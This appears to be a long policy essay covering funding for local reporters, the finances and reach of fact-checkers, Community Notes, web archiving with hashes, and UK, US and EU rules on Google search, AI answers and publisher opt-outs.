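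Over five years, 98 percent of the money in the 10,000 largest philanthropic grants for journalism went to organisations in urban areas, according to the Courier-Herald. Public broadcasters that lost their federal money now need grants too. The poorest rural stations are in the most trouble, because about a tenth of stations relied on federal money for more than 40 percent of their income and rural audiences have less to donate.

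Any public money gives officials some power over the people who report on them, and this is most dangerous locally. In Iowa, the *Aurelia Star* closed in February 2025 after the county board voted not to carry its public notices in the paper. The board may only have wanted to save money, but an editor elsewhere who reads about it will hesitate to annoy a board that buys notices. A council should therefore never decide whether to fund the reporters who cover it. A national or state body can fund them instead, through multi-year grants with published rules and no say over stories.

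Reporting posts like those in the British scheme, paid for by a levy or a state budget through such a body, look like the best choice for the 238 counties. The reporters have a defined job, and their stories can go to every outlet in the region. The British scheme's main weakness is that most of the first posts went to three large publishers, which could use the money to replace reporters they would otherwise have paid themselves. That problem mostly disappears in counties that have no reporters to replace.

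A funder could also test whether reporters change anything, which the studies of closures can't fully establish. It could choose 119 of the counties by lot, fund two reporters in each for a total of about $18 million a year, and offer the rest the same after three years. The lottery would make the two groups alike on average, regardless of why the papers had closed. With a group of that size, the funder could detect only large effects on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a local election had more than one candidate. The difference would need to be about 18 percentage points. The share of board decisions with a firsthand account by an outsider should change far more than that within the first year.

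## Keeping fact-checkers and archives working

A reporter can record what the mayor says at a meeting, but somebody also has to check whether it is true. If the mayor says the town's $60 parking permit is the cheapest in the county, a resident with a free afternoon could look up the fees in the other eleven towns. Professional fact-checkers do this kind of work and publish the evidence, so other people don't have to repeat it.

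### How a fact-check is made

Fact-checkers choose a claim, collect evidence, decide on a verdict and write an article, according to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025). Much of what a mayor says can't be tested. Suppose a mayor calls a town fee "a fair price" and "the cheapest in the county." Only the second claim can be checked, because the first is an opinion. The fact-checker asks the mayor's office where the claim came from, then gets each town's fee schedule from its website or clerk and finds that two towns charge $45.

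That seems to settle it, except that residents over 70 still pay $40 in the mayor's town, less than anyone pays elsewhere. "Mostly false" would be a reasonable verdict, as long as the article explains the exemption. Editors then review the draft. At the US site PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and three editors vote on it. The finished article links to all twelve fee schedules. The International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the field, requires members to document their work well enough for others to replicate it, according to its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). Members must also disclose who funds them and how they correct mistakes.

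### How a ruling reaches other people

Few people visit a fact-checker's website before believing something, so fact-checkers have relied on gateways such as search engines to pass on their verdicts. They add a short piece of code called ClaimReview to an article so that a program can recognise it as a fact-check. The code gives the claim, who made it and the verdict, and Google used it to display verdicts in search results. Fact-checkers have used ClaimReview since 2015, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*, and people in the EU saw tagged fact-checks over 120 million times in six months of 2024.

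Google began removing these displays in mid-2025, Poynter (2025) reported. It said this would streamline the results page and make room for features that people use more. Fact-checkers had supplied the tagged articles for free, according to UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, so the removal did not save Google any fees. An AI assistant could still use the tags to match a question with an existing ruling, but publishers now have less reason to add them. That also makes the number of tagged articles a less reliable measure of how much fact-checking is being published. Ryan (2025) reported in *2025 census* that this number fell from about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to 38,000 a year later. A further fall could mean only that fact-checkers had stopped tagging.

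Meta has given fact-checkers more reach than search results did. Since December 2016 it has paid them to review suspect posts on Facebook and later on its other apps. If they rate a post false, altered or partly false, Meta attaches the fact-check and shows the post to fewer people. Its software also labels copies of the same claim. Meta applied 49.34 million such labels in the EU in 2025 (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States.

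Assistants mostly get fact-checks by crawling the web. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 62.8 percent of organisations let AI crawlers copy their sites, 14.6 percent blocked them, and the rest weren't sure. Only 2.9 percent had an agreement with an AI company. Researchers told NPR that published fact-checks may improve models' answers a good deal, so AI companies are probably getting something valuable without paying for it.

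### Fewer projects and less money

The Duke Reporters' Lab has counted fact-checking projects since 2014. Its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) found 437 on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 closed. The lab revises old counts when it discovers projects it had missed, so its figures for the same date can differ between editions. The 2025 edition gave 443 for June 2025, which would make the decline since then about 1 percent, but the decline is about 4 percent in the revised data.

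A 6 percent fall from the peak is modest, and there are still more than twice as many projects as in 2016. But the count gives a one-person site the same weight as *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which the paper abandoned after its main writer took a buyout in 2025. The count also leaves out cuts at surviving projects. In a February 2026 International Fact-Checking Network survey of 141 organisations, 38.3 percent said they had cut full-time staff in 2025. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2 to 55.5 percent in a year. Audiences grew at 62 percent of the organisations, so lack of interest doesn't explain the cuts.

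In the same survey, 67.2 percent called their finances vulnerable and another 8.8 percent said they were in crisis, 76 percent in total. The reported average share of revenue from Meta fell from 45.5 percent in 2024 to 34.3 percent in 2025, but I would not rely on that comparison.

Ryan's 2025 census describes the earlier figure as an average among participants in Meta's programme only. The 2025 averages for all sources of income add up to 128 percent, so some of them must leave out some of the organisations that answered. The survey's figures on participation are more reliable. The share of organisations in Meta's programme fell from 61.4 to 56.2 percent, and 37.7 percent of those that answered a follow-up question still got more than half their income from the programme.

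### Measuring reliance on one funder

The simplest measure is the largest funder's share of income. In the survey, 56.9 percent of organisations got at least half their revenue from a single source, and only 10.9 percent had no source above 24 percent. But grants from two different bodies may both come from the same company. The network's Global Fact Check Fund, for example, started with $13.2 million from Google and YouTube. An organisation should therefore trace each payment to its original source.

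The share doesn't show how long an organisation could survive without that funder. For that, it needs a second calculation:

months left = reserves / (monthly costs − monthly income from everyone else)

Suppose a fact-checker spends $25,000 a month, of which its main funder provides $15,000 and other funders $10,000, and has $45,000 in the bank. If the main funder left, the savings would run out in three months. If a new grant usually takes nine months to arrange, the main funder could close the organisation by leaving. Reserves of $135,000 would cover the nine months.

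Meta was the main funder of the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center. After Meta pulled back, the center's founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, kept it going by working with companies and government bodies, including the police (Francisco, 2026, *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*). The project with the police was about online scams, and Baatar considers it a success. It would be harder for the center to accept the same money while checking a police claim about an arrest.

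Other fact-checkers are considering selling services. The media executive Peter Erdelyi suggested monitoring misinformation for insurers and writing guides for pharmacists (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). Only two or three of the 20 organisations he had studied survived on donations alone.

| Who pays | Example | How the payer could affect the checking | Safeguard |
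|---|---|---|---|
| A platform | Meta's programme, which had nearly 160 projects in early 2025 | It sets the rules on what to check and can end the contract | Several platforms pay into one fund |
| Foundations | The Global Fact Check Fund | Short grants discourage rulings that might offend donors | Grants for several years, awarded by an outside panel |
| A government body | Police in Mongolia | The fact-checker may avoid claims by that body | A published contract limited to one subject |
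| Businesses | Monitoring for insurers | Staff spend their time on paying clients' subjects | Separate staff for public rulings |
| Readers | Donations | Supporters may leave after an unwelcome ruling | Many small donations |
| A parent newsroom | *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker | The owner can close it | A budget fixed for several years |

Meta already uses its power over the rules to exempt politicians' speech from its fact-checking programme, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. A fund with multi-year contributions from several platforms and foundations looks like the safest design, because no single contributor can pick the claims or shut down a project. Income from readers or services can cover the remaining costs.

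### Bias and belief

When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's US fact-checking programme, he said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, *Community Notes*, 2025). Fact-checkers reply that they follow published standards and that politicians attack them to escape scrutiny. Both sides could be partly right, since a fact-checker could rule fairly on every claim and still choose more claims from one party.

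In a 2023 study, Sian Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact's and Snopes's verdicts on 749 matching claims and found only one real conflict, after allowing for differences in their rating scales. This is good evidence against careless rulings but weaker evidence against bias, because two organisations with the same slant would also agree. The comparison also can't show whether they were biased in choosing which claims to check. A fact-checker could answer a charge of biased selection by drawing some of its claims at random from speeches by all parties and publishing how it selected the others.

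Fact-checks change what people believe, at least when people read them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK and found that they reduced false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, with most effects still detectable more than two weeks later. Asmolov (2026) points out in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* that the effects across the wider research are generally modest and depend on people's politics, and that fact-checks often fail to reach those most likely to believe the falsehood. Porter and Wood showed the fact-checks to their participants, but the mayor's supporters may never come across the one about parking. An assistant or a rival candidate could still use it.

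### Notes written by the crowd

Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X) in 2021, lets volunteers write short corrections to posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and an algorithm shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. If only the mayor's opponents like a note about the parking fee, it stays hidden. Meta replaced its US fact-checking programme with a version of this system.

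The notes that appear are usually accurate. In research cited by *Needs More Ratings* (2026), medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about Covid vaccines accurate. However, notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of the engagement with a post had happened, and most never appear. In 2024, only 8.3 percent of proposed notes on X became visible, according to *Faster and more useful* (2025) by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es. Some of the hidden notes should stay hidden, but one study of election falsehoods found that 74 percent of accurate notes had never been shown to the public.

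Meta reported more than 50,000 notes in the United States after a year and a half. Mündges, who coordinates a European network of fact-checkers, compares this with the 49 million fact-check labels in the EU. The comparison exaggerates the difference in how much checking people did, because one fact-check can label thousands of copies of a post, while each copy needs its own note. Notes still give users less coverage, and Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts that get them.

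Researchers disagree about how much the notes rely on professional fact-checks. Borenstein and colleagues found links to fact-checkers in at least 5 percent of English notes on X and 7 percent of those rated helpful, and concluded that successful notes rely heavily on professionals. Stewart and colleagues looked across languages and called the reliance minimal. The link counts fit this second conclusion better, since about 93 percent of the helpful English notes linked to no fact-checker. But counting links can miss some of the reliance, because a note can cite a newspaper story that drew on a fact-check. The links are also more common on subjects where checking is hardest, such as health and conspiracy theories. Notes with such links became visible more often, 12 percent of the time in Maldita.es's data, either because raters trust fact-checkers or because the posts they addressed were more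 clearly false.

People are also writing a smaller share of Community Notes. X began admitting AI writers in September 2025. By June 2026, one of them, run by X's own team, was producing 52 percent of the notes that X showed widely (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). That writer uses versions of Grok. AI writers have raised the daily number of visible notes by 86 percent, and human raters still decide which ones appear. But when someone asks Grok about a post and then finds a note that agrees with the answer, the same model may have written both.

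In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board urged it not to treat them as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Fact-checking continues during the test, so Meta can compare the two on the same posts. For every post that fact-checkers rate false, it could publish whether a note would have appeared, how many hours earlier or later than the fact-check, and what share of the post's views came before the note. It should count notes that cite the fact-check separately, because they would disappear if fact-checking ended.

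### When states take over fact-checking

Asmolov argues that authoritarian governments no longer need to suppress fact-checking because they can run it themselves. Russia's War on Fakes project uses the language of fact-checking to endorse official accounts and dismiss others. The state-backed site Lapsha.Media invites users to submit supposed fakes, so volunteers end up helping the censors. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name is easily confused with that of the International Fact-Checking Network. The head of the state news agency TASS has said that it uses AI to find false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, with no independent evidence that the system works.

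National AI models could extend this control. Journalists have found that Russian assistants refuse many questions about the war in Ukraine, and Russia has been drafting a law to ban ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Under such a ban, a Russian user who asked a state-approved assistant about a claim could get a state-backed fact-check and have no other assistant to compare it with. Asmolov warns that democracies building their own national models could also end up with incompatible versions of the facts.

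He proposes that AI present competing viewpoints instead of a single verdict, and keep established facts separate from disputed interpretations. He acknowledges that this is largely untested. It could help with a question such as who is to blame for a war, but it would be a poor way to answer whether a shell hit a particular hospital, because a government that wants to hide the answer benefits when the truth looks like one view among several. A better defence is to judge fact-checkers by their evidence. Outsiders can check whether a project links to records they can inspect, and whether it has ever ruled against the government that funds it, but only if the records still exist.

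### Who keeps the old pages

Fact-checkers can check a claim about what a web page used to say only if somebody kept a copy. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 percent of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. A missing page produces an error message, but if a council deletes the exemption for residents over 70 from its parking page without saying so, the new page looks as if it had always been that way.

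The Internet Archive, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has been saving web pages since 1996 and passed a trillion in 2025. Anyone can enter an address in its Wayback Machine to see dated copies of a page or request a new one. It is by far the largest public web archive, so its failures are serious. A cyberattack in October 2024 took it offline for days. Nieman Lab later found that the Archive had saved 87 percent fewer copies of 100 news sites' homepages between mid-May and October 2025 than in the first months of the year, after some of its archiving projects broke down.

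Some publishers now block the Archive because they fear that AI companies will take articles from it without paying. In January 2026 Nieman Lab reported that 241 news sites in nine countries were blocking at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Most of those sites were owned by the company behind *USA Today*. The fear is reasonable, but a publisher's private archive is a poor substitute, because the publisher can alter it. If a newspaper rewrites a false story without saying so, only an outside copy will show the original. The Archive could offer to save articles immediately, release them after a year and block bulk downloads.

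Legal deposit laws require publishers to give copies of their work to national libraries, and since 2013 UK law has also let six libraries copy British websites without asking permission. Readers generally have to visit one of the libraries to see the copies, which protects publishers but is of little use to someone checking a claim at home. A library could help by confirming whether a quoted sentence appeared on a page on a given date, without releasing the article. The United States has no equivalent law for ordinary websites.

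Governments remove their own records too. In early 2025, US agencies took down thousands of web pages and some datasets to comply with President Trump's executive orders, and a judge ordered health agencies to restore some of them. Volunteers in the Data Rescue Project coordinated efforts to save what they could, and Harvard's law library copied more than 311,000 datasets listed on Data.gov, the government's catalogue. These copies preserve data that was already collected, but someone has to pay to run a health survey again to get new data.

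Changes are harder to spot than removals. Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim reported in *The Lancet* in 2025 that agencies had substantially altered 114 of the 232 health datasets they examined, mostly by replacing the word "gender" with "sex". The agencies recorded the change in only 15 of the 114. Someone who downloaded one of the other 99 would have had no reason to look for an older version.

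### What a sound archive needs

Copies are safest when they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of disappearing within ten years. If three copies fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1 percent. If one organisation holds all three and has a 5 percent chance of a bankruptcy or court order that destroys everything, the chance rises to about 5.1 percent. A fourth copy there barely helps. At least three organisations, in more than one country, should therefore hold copies, and they should not all rent storage from the same company.

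An archive also needs a way to tell whether a file has changed. It can use a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing $60 to $40 in the council minutes would produce a completely different hash. The archive should calculate the hash on the day it saves the file and send it to the other organisations, because anyone who can alter a file can also replace a hash stored beside it. It should use two hashing methods, in case someone finds a way to alter a file without changing one of the hashes. In the LOCKSS programme, which began at Stanford, libraries' computers have long compared their copies this way and repaired any that differ.

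A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the archive saved it, but not that the archive saved the page honestly. Two archives that visit the page separately can confirm each other's copies, but they have to compare the text, because the hashes will usually differ if the advertisements or the time on the page have changed.

A town library can do this for its council at little cost. Each month it can save the new minutes, agendas and fee schedules, calculate their hashes, and send copies of the files and hashes to a university in another state, a library abroad and the Internet Archive. Once a year, somebody should pick 100 files at random, retrieve them from one of the other organisations and check that they open and match their hashes. If the council later denies that it promised to keep the $40 fee for residents over 70, the library can produce the minutes and the hash it sent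 abroad that month.

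## Keeping the routes to original sources open

A library's saved copy of the council minutes only helps people who can find it. Most people looking for it will start at Google or an AI assistant, and the company that runs that service makes decisions that affect whether they reach the minutes.

### Where a gateway can close a route

| Decision | How residents could lose the minutes | Rule that could keep a second route open |
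|---|---|---|
| Crawling | The council's site admits Google's crawler and turns others away | Public bodies let any well-behaved crawler copy their records |
| Indexing | The gateway leaves the minutes out of its index | Rivals can get a list of known pages or use a public index |
| Ranking | The minutes appear on the fourth page of results | The same criteria for every site, with notice of changes and a way to complain |
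| Answering | A summary gives the fee without the exemption, and people stop there | Publishers can keep pages out of AI answers and stay in ordinary results |
| Linking | The answer cites a rewritten news story, or nothing | Clear attribution with a working link |
| Default placement | A new phone sends every question to one company | No exclusive deals, and a real choice of provider |

Crawling is the easiest of these to fix. A website's robots.txt file lists the pages crawlers should avoid. If the council's file admits only Google, residents can search the minutes only through Google or a company that licenses Google's results. The council can let in other crawlers by editing the file, and it loses nothing because it doesn't sell advertising beside its minutes. The gateway makes most of the other decisions, so outsiders need either a rule that binds it or another gateway.

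### How far rankings sway opinion

Ranking matters partly because people seldom read well past the first few results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested its influence in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In most of their experiments, Americans used a mock search engine to read about the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first. In the largest US experiment, this raised the number who would vote for that candidate by about 37 percent, equivalent to a rise from 50 people in 100 to about 69.

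Those Americans knew almost nothing about Australian politics and had no other source. Among Indian voters during the real 2014 election campaign, the increase was only about a tenth. A 2017 follow-up found that a prominent warning about biased results roughly halved the effect, and that alternating between pages for each side removed it. Epstein and Li (2024) found that biased results also shifted opinions on less political subjects.

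Tim Draws and colleagues (2021) got a different result in a preregistered experiment. They gave people with mild opinions on a debated topic a balanced set of search results and changed only the order. The order did not affect how far opinions moved, but people seemed to move towards whichever view was more common in the pages they had read.

These findings are consistent if ranking matters mainly because it determines which pages people open. The order of results has little effect on someone who reads several pages from both sides, but someone who reads only the top of a lopsided list sees one side. People who get an AI summary may not open any pages, so rules about what goes into an answer probably matter at least as much as rules about the order of links.

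### The UK's requirements for publishers

The UK has written the most detailed rules for a single gateway. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. This status means that a company has entrenched market power, and it lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules written for that company. It is not a finding that Google broke the law. Google handles more than 90 percent of UK searches (Wraight, 2026, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*).

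| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | The CMA proposes four requirements |
| 3 June 2026 | It imposes the publisher requirement |
| 17 June 2026 | It imposes fair-ranking and data-portability requirements |
| 3 December 2026 | Most of the publisher rules take effect |
| 17 December 2026 | Google must comply with the fair-ranking rules |
| 3 March 2027 | Google must offer publishers control over individual pages |

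Publishers could previously keep their text out of Google's AI Overviews only by also giving up the extract under their ordinary search links. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) makes Google offer separate controls. A publisher can withhold its pages from grounding, in which a model retrieves pages and writes an answer from them. It can also withhold them from training, including fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model for a particular job). Google may not lower a site's ranking or change how it appears in ordinary results because the site opted out.

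Page-level control will let a newspaper offer its notice of next week's council meeting to the AI and withhold its investigation of the ambulance contract. Google objected that this would require constant re-crawling and confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling, and Google later said it could build the controls in nine months.

The controls have gaps. Google can't pay somebody else to copy a site that has opted out, but it can still use open datasets containing the same pages. It also doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned. A publisher also can't appear in AI Overviews while staying out of AI Mode. Some publishers wanted that option because they felt they needed to stay at the top of the results page.

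Google must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give people a clear way to reach them. The CMA had planned to say that this covered any page that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google warned that it might have to display dozens of irrelevant sources, and the CMA dropped the phrase.

The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google publish figures on the accuracy of its AI answers, because rivals wouldn't have to publish theirs and the CMA had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than they were. The decision is fair to Google, but it doesn't help people find out how accurate these services are. Although Google must describe how it measures accuracy, people will still need outside audits to learn the error rate. A newspaper whose story the AI misreports won't get a special complaints process either, so its options are to click the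 thumbs-down button or withdraw the page.

### Counting the clicks from AI answers

Under the third part of the publisher requirement, Google must tell each site how often Google's AI features showed a link to it and how often people followed that link. Google must also label those visits so that publishers can see whether the visitors stayed, subscribed or left at once. Publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA accepted combined figures after Google said that the two were merging and that separate figures would be volatile.

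*UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend its controls beyond the UK. They reached all sites worldwide by September, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026). Google added click data on 1 December, two days before the UK deadline. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) explains that Google groups the searches into topics and withholds individual queries for privacy reasons. A local paper may therefore learn that people found it through questions about parking, but not that they were asking about the exemption for residents over 70.

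Google said its AI features send "billions of clicks" to websites every week. It added that half of the sites appearing daily in those features get a higher click-through rate from them than from Search overall. Publishers can't tell from either claim whether they are gaining or losing readers. Suppose ordinary results show a page 1,000 times and people open it 20 times, a rate of 2 percent. If an AI feature takes over those searches, shows the page 300 times and brings 9 visits, the rate rises to 3 percent, but the page loses more than half its readers.

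Many publishers had asked the CMA to require separate crawlers for search and AI, a stronger measure that would have let them block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA judged this equally effective but more expensive. It argued that somebody would still have to monitor whether Google moved pages between its search and AI systems internally, which is a good point. Its decision not to begin with an independent audit is harder to defend. The CMA will rely on Google's own compliance reports, every six months in the first year, though it can commission an outside expert if it has concerns.

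### Fair ranking and the missing help for rivals

The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results, including the sources in its AI features, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google may not favour a site because it advertises or has signed a commercial deal, and it must judge its own content by the same standards as everyone else's. New features are exempt from equal treatment for as long as Google needs to work out where they belong on the page, normally no more than six months.

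Google must give publishers at least 30 business days' notice of changes they can respond to, such as a new spam policy, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. A publisher whose site has been penalised by Google's staff can ask for a review and should get an answer within 14 business days. If staff have removed the site from the index altogether, the publisher can use an outside dispute process.

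The rule for spotting wider harm is less convincing. Google must alert the CMA if at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days. The CMA counts each title separately, so a newspaper group with 50 papers could trigger an alert on its own. A change that hurt only a dozen Welsh-language papers wouldn't reach the threshold, though the papers could still write to the CMA.

Google's public and formal responses differed in tone. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) called some proposals disproportionate and warned that they would reduce its ability to innovate and invest in the UK. A few weeks later, in March, Google (2026) said it supported the goals of fairness and publisher control. Google won several changes, including the volume threshold for complaints, which it had suggested. SCiDA, a research team that studies digital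 competition, reported concern at the CMA's meetings that Google would interpret vague requirements in ways that minimised their effect on competition.

None of the three requirements gives rivals access to Google's index or its combined records of what people click, or a place on anyone's phone. The data-portability rule lets individual users send their own search data to authorised companies such as rewards platforms, according to Telecompaper's *CMA imposes new fair ranking, data portability requirements on Google Search*. A rival can't build a search engine from a few thousand volunteers' histories. The UK rules so far usefully make Google a fairer gateway, but they don't create an alternative to it.

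### The US case and what shared data contains

American courts have done more to help rivals. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly through contracts that made it the default on phones and in browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for this placement in 2021. Mehta also found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing did in over 17 years.

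In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some data with qualified competitors. He let Google keep paying to be the default and refused to make it sell Chrome.

| What a search engine needs | What the order gives a rival | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of pages | One copy of Google's list, with dates and a spam score for each page | Pages that appear later |
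| The text of the pages | Nothing | Permission to crawl sites that admit only Google |
| Signs of quality | The spam score | Google's other measures of quality and popularity |
| Records of what people search for and click | Some of Google's records, with privacy protections | A continuing supply as large as Google's |
| Users | An end to exclusive deals | The money to outbid Google for defaults |

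The list of addresses would save a rival a lot of searching for pages, but it would soon go out of date. It would include last year's minutes if Google had indexed them, but not next month's. The click records are more valuable because they help a rival learn which results people want. If most people who search for "resident permit over 70" skip the council's home page and open the minutes, the rival can rank the minutes higher.

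Rivals can also buy search results from Google for a limited time while they build their own systems. This helps them attract users, but someone who compares Google with a service that buys Google's results is consulting the same source twice.

Google and the antitrust enforcers have both appealed. In July 2026, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported that the enforcers wanted to keep the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported the states' argument that Google would otherwise remain free to buy future defaults with the proceeds of its past conduct. Google wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes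 Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

Google and the antitrust enforcers are also still fighting over the details of the remedies. Google told the trial court that the enforcers' proposals went beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. A rival deciding whether to pay for a new index therefore can't be sure what data it will get, or for how long.

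### European rules on search data and AI

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines data on what people search for, see and click, with personal details removed. Google's first dataset covered more than a billion different queries, but only those that at least 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. The rival search engine DuckDuckGo complained that this threshold excluded about 99 percent of queries.

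The threshold protects privacy, because a rare query can contain somebody's name and illness. But it removes the local questions for which a second search engine would be most useful. If twelve residents search for the over-70s exemption, no rival will learn which page had the answer. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether providers of AI chatbots qualify to receive it.

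The Commission had already opened a separate investigation, in December 2025, into whether Google was using publishers' pages in its AI features without paying them fairly or giving them a real way to refuse. It has also considered whether to treat ChatGPT as a very large search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, above the law's threshold of 45 million. Designation would require OpenAI to pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. That access could help fact-checkers more than another competitor would, because outsiders can currently see the answers but not how often people receive them.

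### What choice screens achieved

A choice screen asks people to pick a search engine instead of giving them a default. The results so far are mostly disappointing. Francesco Decarolis and colleagues found that the screen on Android phones in Europe reduced Google's share by less than one percentage point. The fall was far larger in Russia, where Yandex was a strong local competitor. ICLE, a US law and economics think tank, cites Europe's screens for browsers and Android phones as evidence that choice screens have modest effects that don't last.

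The CMA revised its proposal in September 2026. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google would have to offer up to 12 providers on Android phones and in Chrome, remind people of their choice once a year, and let them try a rival for at least a week before committing. AI assistants could qualify if they worked properly as search tools. The consultation closed on 9 October, and on 5 November the CMA was still considering the responses.

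The trial period is the most promising part. In the Bing experiment by Allcott and colleagues, paying people to try Bing won over far more of them than asking them to choose. Without payment, fewer people will try an alternative, and those who do will probably be keener on it already. The CMA's *Proposed User Choice CR roundtable summary* estimates that showing the screen in Chrome on desktop computers and Apple devices would reach another 15 to 35 million users. If 1.2 percent of them switched, as did the unpaid group in the experiment, that would be 180,000 to 420,000 people. This could sustain a small search engine but would barely change Google's share.

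The News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, wants the CMA to keep assistants off the screen. It argues that they send few visitors to websites, often show no ordinary results below the answer, and don't have to honour publishers' opt-outs, as Google now does. Moving people from Google to such an assistant would reduce concentration but could make sources harder to reach. The CMA could avoid this by admitting only assistants that offer a plain list of results and honour the opt-outs.

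### Public indexes and public models

A public index would give new search engines somewhere to start. With €8.5 million from the EU, 14 European institutions built the Open Web Index and opened it to outside users in 2025. It covers well over a billion web addresses, and researchers and small companies can build specialised search engines on it. Google's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, according to testimony in the US case. The European index is therefore too small to replace Google, but a specialised search engine, such as one for council minutes, needs far fewer documents.

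Common Crawl, a US nonprofit founded in 2007, copies two to three billion pages in a typical crawl and lets anyone download them. Stefan Baack found in a 2024 report for Mozilla that at least 64 percent of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 had used Common Crawl's data. But Common Crawl doesn't rank the pages, as a search service would. Its openness also creates the gap in the UK rules, since Google can use an open dataset that contains pages a publisher has withheld from Google itself.

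Two small European search engines, Ecosia and Qwant, have formed a joint company to build their own index, which they began using for some searches in France in 2025. Both had depended heavily on results from Microsoft and Google. That dependence is risky because a supplier can withdraw access, as Microsoft did in August 2025 when it closed the interface through which many developers had bought Bing's results. An index that other search engines can share is a better defence against this than another brand on the screen where users choose a search engine, though Ecosia and Qwant's index is a commercial service that could also become more expensive or close.

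Governments can support AI models too. Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and method, so researchers can look for the origin of an error, which they can't do with ChatGPT. Anyone can download the model and run it during an outage. It is much weaker than the leading commercial assistants, and it was trained partly on datasets derived from Common Crawl, so it may share their mistakes. It would be useful to fact-checkers mainly because no company can change it without notice. A library would still need to connect it to a search index before asking it about last week's council vote.

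### If reliable publishers leave the answers

A newspaper that uses its right to opt out of AI answers may keep more of its readers, but everyone who relies on those answers may get worse ones.

If only one newspaper opts out of Google's AI Overviews, it probably won't get its readers back. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, an Overview at the top of the page nearly halved clicks. If ten papers cover a story and one opts out, Google can write the same summary from the other nine. The paper that left still gets fewer clicks, and it also loses its link in the summary. If all ten leave and Google shows no summary, they and other sites could share the clicks they had lost to it.

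A town's only paper is in a stronger position and often has the most to gain from opting out, because nobody else has the story. Its absence would also do the most damage to assistants' answers. Without its report on the ambulance contract, an assistant would have to rely on the council's account or a Facebook group.

The evidence that opting out protects readership is weak. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman (2025) found that large publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers lost 23 percent of their total traffic and 14 percent of their human visitors, relative to those that didn't. Lost referrals can't easily explain the fall, because assistants probably sent these sites far less than 14 percent of their visitors. The publishers that blocked crawlers may also have differed from the others in other ways. The study predates Google's new controls, which affect a much larger source of visits.

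The evidence is better that reliable publishers are more likely to opt out. NewsGuard found in 2024 that 67 percent of the sites with its top score asked AI crawlers to stay away, while most low-quality sites didn't. Wack found that chatbots make more errors when reliable sources are scarce, which suggests that these opt-outs could harm the answers. ICLE also warns that opt-outs may degrade answers. The CMA, however, doesn't expect letting publishers opt out of training to affect quality significantly, because Google already has a huge index and can pay for material it needs.

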